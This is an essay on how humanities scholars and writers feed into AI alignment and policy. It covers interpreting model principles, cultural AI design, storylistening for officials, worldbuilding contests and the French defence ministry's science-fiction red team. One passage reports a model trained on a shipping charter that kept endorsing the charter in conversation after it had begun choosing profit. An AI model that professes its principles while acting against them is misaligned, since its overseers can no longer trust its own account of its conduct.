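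Writers who still want to help could let an AI character face a real temptation and give its reasons for resisting. The temptation would also supply the conflict that a story about a perfect society lacks. But a novelist who gives every machine a conscience to improve future chatbots will mislead human readers about the machines they have to govern. When people and models need different stories, the novelist should probably write for the people, since a developer can commission something else for the model.

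## Reports from practice: humanities scholars and writers in policy and AI development

Developers can commission stories for their models, and they also write principles for the models to follow, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. Someone then has to decide what each principle means in a particular case. Judges, theologians and literary scholars have done this for centuries with laws, scriptures and poems.

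### Principles and cases

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that alignment includes the same kind of work. Razeghi, who is at Harvard's engineering school, reasons roughly like this:

1. A general principle leaves open which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read it and how much it should count against other principles.
2. Whoever applies the principle therefore has to make a further judgement.
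3. During training, people or models make that judgement when they compare two answers and mark one as better. The mark doesn't record their reasons.
4. The finished model makes more such judgements whenever it answers, refuses or asks a question.

*Hermeneutics* is the study of interpretation. It began with the Bible and the Greek and Roman classics. One of its main ideas is the hermeneutic circle, in which readers need some sense of the whole text to understand a part, and then revise their sense of the whole in light of that part. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer thought that working out what a rule requires in a new case is part of understanding the rule. For example, the Bible forbids work on the Sabbath, so the rabbis who developed Jewish law had to settle what counts as work, and they listed 39 kinds. They also had to settle whether people may do such work to save a life, and decided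 that they must.

Razeghi's evidence comes from *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), in which Maarten Buyl and colleagues examined the comparisons that developers use in training. In a large share of these comparisons, two principles favour different answers or no principle decides the matter, so the label can't be derived from the principles. Annotators sometimes disagreed even when every relevant principle favoured the same answer. Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", in which a system appears to follow an admirable list of principles while the people labelling the data make the real decisions.

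Suppose a model has a principle of respecting people's autonomy, and a woman asks it how to hide her father's heart tablets in his food. He has dementia and keeps refusing them. If autonomy means that nobody should override what a person says now, the model should decline and suggest ways to persuade him. But autonomy could also mean living by one's considered wishes. Before his illness, the father took the tablets every day and said he wanted to see his grandchildren grow up. On this reading, the model should help, starting by telling her to ask a pharmacist which tablets are safe to crush.

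Lawyers and doctors have already dealt with this problem. In England, carers may hide medicine in food only if the patient can't make the decision himself and the people responsible for his care agree that hiding it is in his best interests. Someone still has to assess the father, but a developer who knew the rule would at least know which facts the model should collect.

The example also shows a limit of Razeghi's argument as a case for the humanities. The argument establishes that somebody has to interpret the principle, but here a lawyer or a nurse would be more useful than an expert on Henry James. Literary training probably matters more in disputes about the words themselves, such as whether a cruel story about a politician is satire.

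### Can anyone test an interpretation?

An engineer can accept all of this and still ask how to tell a good interpretation from a bad one. The difference between two interpretations matters to a developer only if it leads to different behaviour, which somebody should be able to measure.

Razeghi largely agrees, and recommends measures that Buyl and colleagues devised. Suppose annotators label 1,000 comparisons. The principles agree in 400 and give no guidance in 250. In the other 350, helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. Annotators must then use their own judgment in 600 cases. If they go against the principles in 40 of the 400 clear cases, their *arbitrariness* is 10%. If they prefer the helpful answer in 245 of the 350 conflicts, helpfulness has priority 70% of the time, regardless of the ranking the company has published.

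Developers should probably publish such figures, but these figures mostly measure consistency. A model that always put helpfulness first would be perfectly consistent, and would help the daughter deceive a father who was capable of deciding for himself. A more demanding test would use a few hundred versions of her question, changing one fact at a time. The model's answer should change if the father can still make his own decisions, but not if he has a different surname. People would still have to interpret the case to decide which facts ought to matter, but they would have to do so before seeing the results.

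Razeghi also wants annotators or models to record why they let one principle override another, as judges do in written opinions. This safeguard works better with people than with models. The model that Baines and colleagues trained on a shipping charter kept endorsing the charter in conversation after it had begun to choose profit instead.

Another of Razeghi's points concerns who writes the answers in a test. Many tests use a fixed set of answers that the model didn't write, but users see what the model writes for itself. Razeghi limits how far the average penalty for bad answers can differ between the two:

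|penalty on own answers − penalty on fixed answers| ≤ 2*L* × *TV*

Here *L* is the largest penalty for a single answer. *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of answers are, from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose the fixed set has 60% good answers, 30% refusals and 10% harmful answers, while the model produces 70%, 5% and 25%. Then

*TV* = ½ × (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.25

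If a harmful answer has a penalty of 1 and the others have a penalty of 0, the average penalties are 0.10 and 0.25, a gap of 0.15. The formula allows a gap of up to 0.5, which is looser than necessary, because with penalties between 0 and 1 the gap can never exceed *TV* itself.

A stranger feature of the formula is that Razeghi defines the penalty on the fixed answers so that it is the same for every model, since the model under test didn't write any of them. Testers usually ask a model to choose between two fixed answers, and they need to know whether choosing well predicts answering well. OpenAI's experiment with documents about good and bad AIs suggests that it may not, because the differences on multiple-choice questions mostly disappeared in conversation.

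### Doing AI Differently

The largest attempt to bring the humanities into the design of AI is British. In July 2025 the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI), the University of Edinburgh and the Arts and Humanities Research Council published a white paper called *Doing AI Differently*, in partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. Its premise is that AI output is now more like the works humanities scholars study than like an equation or a spreadsheet. The foundation's launch announcement, *Why cultural complexity need to be built into AI design*, compares AI with social media, which companies released with few safeguards and judged by crude engagement metrics.

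Two further concerns in the white paper are that a few designs dominate the industry, so their flaws spread to many products, and that people who rely on AI may become worse at thinking for themselves. In response, the paper proposes *interpretive technologies*, systems that represent several valid perspectives instead of producing a single answer. It also calls for research into alternatives to the dominant designs, and for "ensembles" in which AI strengthens human judgement without replacing it.

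The worry about a few dominant designs seems justified, but interpretation may not require a new design. A current chatbot will supply three readings of a poem if asked. Knowing when several perspectives are valid is harder. A family planning a funeral may want to hear about several traditions, while a parent who asks whether measles is dangerous needs one answer.

The Arts and Humanities Research Council and its Canadian counterpart then provided funding. *Shaping AI design through the humanities*, from the council's parent body, the British research funder UKRI, invites researchers to apply individually, without a team or a finished idea. They form teams and devise projects at intensive workshops called sandpits. Each project is supposed to build a working prototype with measurable improvements, create new benchmarks for qualities such as cultural sensitivity, and show that humanities methods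 directly influenced the design.

These conditions answer the engineer's objection fairly well, but the benchmarks will be difficult to design. Suppose 60% of readers in one community and 20% in another find one answer respectful, while 40% of readers in each find a second answer respectful. If the communities have equal numbers of readers, both answers score 40% overall. Averaging the communities would obscure the disagreement that the project is meant to study, so the benchmark would have to report each community separately.

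UKRI also admits that, if the initiative succeeds, AI that understands cultural meaning better could manipulate particular groups, appropriate their culture on a large scale or replace curators and cultural analysts. By UKRI's count, the initiative has involved more than 150 researchers across six continents. No prototype or benchmark from the funding call seems to be public yet, so there is no way to tell whether the approach works.

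### From Eliza Doolittle to Siri

Nina Beguš, who proposed the "artificial humanities", dates the idea to 2012. Apple had recently launched Siri, and Beguš saw that a voice assistant was a new kind of product, meant to feel like a companion. In Nautilus' *Making AI More Human*, Beguš explains that its makers faced questions that measurement alone couldn't answer, such as whether an assistant should be a tool, a teacher or a friend, and which values it should have by default.

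Beguš answered by studying the history of talking machines, which she begins with Pygmalion, the sculptor in Ovid's *Metamorphoses* who falls in love with his statue. In Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, a phonetics professor teaches Eliza Doolittle, a flower seller, to speak like a duchess. Beguš regards the scenes in which Eliza tries to pass as a lady as a series of Turing tests, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum named his chatbot ELIZA after Shaw's character, and was disturbed by how readily people treated it as human.

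A product team that knows this history may notice that it is building an artificial woman who is eager to please, and ask whether it intended to. The team would need to study its users, not just the history, to learn whether the design is harmful, since a friendly human voice may simply be the easiest one to use.

Beguš has also run an experiment, reported in *Experimental Narratives*, in which she gave crowdworkers and two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same prompts about someone who creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. The models' stories were more progressive about gender and sexuality than the people's, but less imaginative. As a literary scholar, Beguš knew which myth to test, and using identical prompts allowed a fair comparison. Both models have since been replaced several times, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

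In another collaboration, the cultural historian Catherine Clarke and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan gave a chatbot the opening of a story and asked it to continue. According to Scientific American, crude instructions produced flat stories, while more refined instructions produced more literary prose. This is useful to anyone writing with a chatbot, but it doesn't address how developers build one. Neither experiment appears to have changed a product.

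Beguš suggests a simple exercise in which a company considers how a use of AI would affect one person, then a small group, then a whole society. An AI companion might comfort a lonely widower, but his daughter might visit less often because he seems happier. In a country where millions of people have such companions, fewer might learn to put up with each other. These examples are not forecasts, but a company that surveys only satisfied customers would miss any effects on families and society.

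### The history that technologists prefer

Executives often use history to justify what they are doing, and historians can check those justifications. Ada Palmer, an early modern historian at the University of Chicago, and Ken Liu discuss with Beatrice Erkers why people in Silicon Valley like to compare the present to the Renaissance and to the age of empires. Palmer thinks people in a crisis always look to other periods, and that technologists choose the ones they associate with disruptive inventions. They also read a lot of fiction about empires, because an empire puts power in the hands of a few characters. She says it is much harder to write a novel about a republic with dozens of interlocking offices, or about the European Union.

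Liu suspects that the comparisons also serve as excuses. Medieval Venetians stole the body of St Mark from Alexandria to prove their city was a great Christian one, and people who are changing the world today can similarly claim to be agents of history. Palmer connects this with "Great Forces" history, in which impersonal forces drive events and individuals hardly matter. If a development is inevitable, nobody has to defend a decision to bring it about. Liu and colleagues don't show that any executive reasons this way, but an official who hears that AI is the new printing press can still ask which decisions the speaker is leaving out.

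Palmer also counts the computer as a single revolution like Gutenberg's, with the internet, mobile phones and generative AI as its later effects, just as printing led to pamphlets and eventually to newspapers. She rejects the idea that the world has had six such revolutions in a row, about ten years apart. Her view is a good corrective to analysis that goes back only five years. But the analogy with printing is imperfect, because a press could only copy a pamphlet that somebody had written, whereas a language model can write one. Counting one revolution instead of six doesn't settle how much this difference matters.

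Liu's example of customer service is easier to check. He says it was respected professional work forty years ago, but companies then reduced it to reading from scripts, which made it easy to replace the workers with language models. If he is right, companies should have automated scripted jobs sooner than similar jobs in which staff used their own judgement. An economist could test this with employment records. If it is true, governments might pay more attention to how companies redesign jobs before AI arrives.

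### Storylistening for officials

The officials in these examples would have to find such arguments themselves. In *How to do evidence synthesis*, Tasker, Dillon and Craig (2025) describe two projects, one on nuclear policy and one on uses of space, that tried to bring the expert study of stories to officials. Both relied on *synthesis*, a summary of what a field knows about a question, written for people outside it. Scientists routinely do this for governments, but most of the literary scholars in the space project had never heard of it.

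The nuclear project had little time or money. Its advisory board interviewed seven practitioners about what they wanted to know, then commissioned ten papers of at most 1,500 words, each covering one area of literature. The papers provided material for a workshop of researchers and practitioners.

The space project was larger, and the University of Bristol names the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, as the project's principal policy "client". According to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Future uses of space* (2025), the steering group also included people from the European Space Agency and the London Institute of Space Policy and Law. Seven scholars wrote papers of 7,000 to 8,000 words on subjects such as science fiction about terraforming (making another planet habitable) and stories that treat space as a frontier or an ocean.

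Whether people think of the Moon as a frontier or as the high seas could affect policy. Those who think of a frontier will ask who gets to claim land there, though a 1967 treaty forbids countries to do so, while those who think of the high seas are more likely to ask who must rescue a stranded crew and who clears up the wreckage. A scholar can show an official that a strategy document has adopted one of these metaphors without discussing it.

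The team had expected to summarise criticism about stories, but often found it more useful to summarise the stories themselves. It also found impartiality difficult. Tasker and colleagues wonder whether a literary scholar could give equal treatment to Edward Bellamy's socialist utopia *Looking Backward* and the novels of Ayn Rand, which helped to shape American libertarianism.

The project produced a 55-page report, *Reading the Stars* (2024), along with templates for others to use. It isn't known to have changed a decision. As their example of the shift that narrative evidence can create, Tasker and colleagues give a long discussion of how overlapping networks of organisations might govern space. *Reading the Stars* concedes that using its findings in policy "typically requires determination". It came out in November 2024, more than a year after the project ended, and Tasker and colleagues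 warn that policy can move on while researchers are still perfecting their advice. The clearest sign of interest elsewhere, though a small one, is that a tender document for a foresight project at Defra, Britain's environment ministry, cites Dillon and Craig's book.

### Prizes for friendly futures

The Future of Life Institute held a worldbuilding competition in which entrants had to imagine a non-dystopian 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. One entry featured a central AI that distributes goods fairly, another had digital nations with no physical borders, and a third had artificial governance programs that argue for peace.

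The institute first ran its scriptwriting contest in 2022 with the organisation Hollywood, Health & Society. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally. The first murder in a generation shakes the residents' faith in the AI. In another entry, AI has moved heavy industry off the planet and nature has recovered.

These contests have produced many imagined worlds, and the institute has also planned a free worldbuilding course and maps that show how different choices could lead to different futures. No law or company policy is known to have come from this work. The contests may have helped close the "imagination gap" that Vicsek and Pinter found between students' ideas of bad and good futures. The institute could test this by asking entrants and a comparison group to describe a good future before and after the contest.

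The rule against dystopias makes the entries less useful as evidence. If every team has to describe a good future, the judges can't learn how many of the futures would have gone wrong, or at which point. They might learn more by asking each team for the most likely way its world could fail.

### Novelists at the French defence ministry

The French defence ministry launched the Red Team Défense in 2019. An Assemblée nationale record describes about ten science fiction authors, screenwriters and illustrators, with scientific experts to help them. In military language, a red team plays the enemy to expose weaknesses. Florence Parly, the minister at the time, told the writers, "Surprise us! Shake us up!" Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022) explain in *La Red Team Défense* that none of the writers had military experience and that their job was to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060.

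The ministry looked so far ahead because a nuclear missile submarine takes more than twenty years to develop and then patrols for about thirty, so one that engineers began planning in 2022 will have to cope with the conflicts of the 2070s. Roussié and colleagues think ordinary forecasting relies too heavily on past events to prepare anyone for conflicts that distant. The writers therefore began from hypotheses the armed forces considered unthinkable and worked out the consequences, while scientists and soldiers kept the results plausible.

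The first scenario, "P-Nation", appeared in December 2020. In the 2030s, ecological disasters displace millions of people, and frightened governments implant chips in their citizens. Refugees and people who refuse the chips gather in floating shanty towns, form a nation without territory and raid the coasts for supplies. The programme's last two public scenarios came out in June 2023. Université PSL, which ran the programme for the Ministère des Armées, says one concerns conflict in space and the other an army whose soldiers receive skills instantly through brain implants. The ministry recorded the end of the programme's exploratory phase that year.

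The public scenarios haven't led to any known decision. Roussié and colleagues mention two documents as signs that the subject of "P-Nation" was urgent: a new military energy strategy and a report on how armed forces take account of climate change. But Parly presented the strategy in about September 2020, before the scenario appeared, and the report came out only a month after the scenario, so the writers probably had little influence on either. Part of the Red Team's work is secret and may have had effects that nobody outside the ministry can see.

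Success would be hard to recognise even with access to the secret files. *The French army's Red Team program* describes the stories as meant to provoke the military into preventing the events they depict. If floating cities never attack France, the army may have prepared well, or the threat may never have been real. An evaluator would have to look for preparations the army made because of the story and judge whether they were worth the money.

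The political scientist Eric Sangar is the programme's harshest critic. In *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* (2025), he examines "Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold", a story in which people retreat into sealed virtual communities called safe spheres. The civilian authorities can't cope, so the army breaks up the spheres and reunites the nation. Sangar argues that such plots present the armed forces as the country's only saviour and make it easier to accept soldiers in roles that the constitution denies them. The stories reached a large audience because the ministry published them with videos and illustrations and the first collection became a bestseller.

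His reading of the plot is persuasive, but it can't show how the plot affected public opinion. Writers who work for an army will also tend to write about problems an army can solve, even if no one tells them to. A minister who relied on these scenarios would hear much more about operations against the safe spheres than about schools or regulating the companies that built the spheres.

Other countries have commissioned similar work. The American writers P. W. Singer and August Cole wrote *Stories from the future* (2021) under contract for the British defence ministry. In Australia, Joanne Anderton wrote scenarios about drones for Trusted Autonomous Systems. Marshall, Jennings and Anderton (2023) observe in *Science fiction for hire* that commissioned stories tend to concentrate on technology and neglect the characters. A reviewer of Singer and Cole's novel *Ghost Fleet*, for instance, complained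 that "the passion is missing". Marshall and colleagues regard this as a feature of the form, but it removes much of the reason for hiring a novelist. The story of Marian in the housing office was useful because it showed her fear of her manager, and a version that described only the software would have added little to what the test scores already showed.

### Why it is hard to know what works

Officials who want to use this kind of work have no agreed way to tell good from bad. Governments often treat randomised trials and statistics as the standard of rigour, which a close reading can't meet. Tasker and colleagues answer that humanities scholars have demanding methods of their own, including archival research, knowledge of earlier criticism and peer review. They also quote a former government chief scientific adviser describing a senior scientist who said that high-quality research made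 him "tingle". Scientists do rely on judgement, but they usually have other checks.

One partial check would be to see whether independent scholars reach the same findings. Suppose two teams study the same stories for the same policy question, and each selects the ten most important findings from about forty candidates. If they chose at random, they would agree on

10 × 10/40 = 2.5

findings on average. An overlap of seven would suggest that the method finds something in the stories, while an overlap of three would suggest that the findings depend mostly on who was reading. Two teams could still share a mistake, particularly if they trained in the same department.

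Many scholars hesitate to take part because working for a government can seem to mean giving up the right to oppose it. Tasker and colleagues reply that an unwelcome message may have more influence when it comes from an insider, and that different scholars can play different roles. This is reasonable for space policy, but less comfortable when an army has classified a novelist's scenario, since the public can't find out what the novelist helped to plan. Career incentives also discourage scholars. Britain's 2021 assessment of university research gave credit for originality, but a synthesis mostly reports other people's findings.

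Money adds to the problem. Marshall and colleagues point out that commissions may pay writers better than publishers do, while pressing them to convince readers of a particular view. The Future of Life Institute paid for hopeful stories and the French army paid for stories about threats, and both received what they had asked for. Storylistening is less exposed to this pressure because most of its stories already exist, but the client still sets the question. The Government Office for Science asked how narrative evidence could help to "advance the UK's Science and Technology Strategic Advantage". A scholar who concluded that pursuing advantage in space was a mistake would have had trouble fitting that into the answer. Sponsors could reduce the problem by letting an independent panel choose the stories and by publishing the ones that embarrass them.

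Sponsors mostly count what they have produced. They can list seventeen synthesis papers, three seasons of scenarios, a bestseller and 150 researchers on six continents, but these figures don't show whether the work changed anyone's decisions. A proper trial would pair policy teams working on the same question, randomly give one team in each pair narrative evidence, and ask judges who don't know which team received it to pick the better plan. If there were six pairs and the evidence had no benefit, the teams that received it would still have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six and about an 11% chance of winning at least five, so a five-to-one result would be only weak support for a benefit.

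An easier first step would be to ask people who attended the space workshop, held at the RAF Club in London, what they have done differently since. They might overstate the workshop's effect, but if an official names a particular document, an evaluator can check it.
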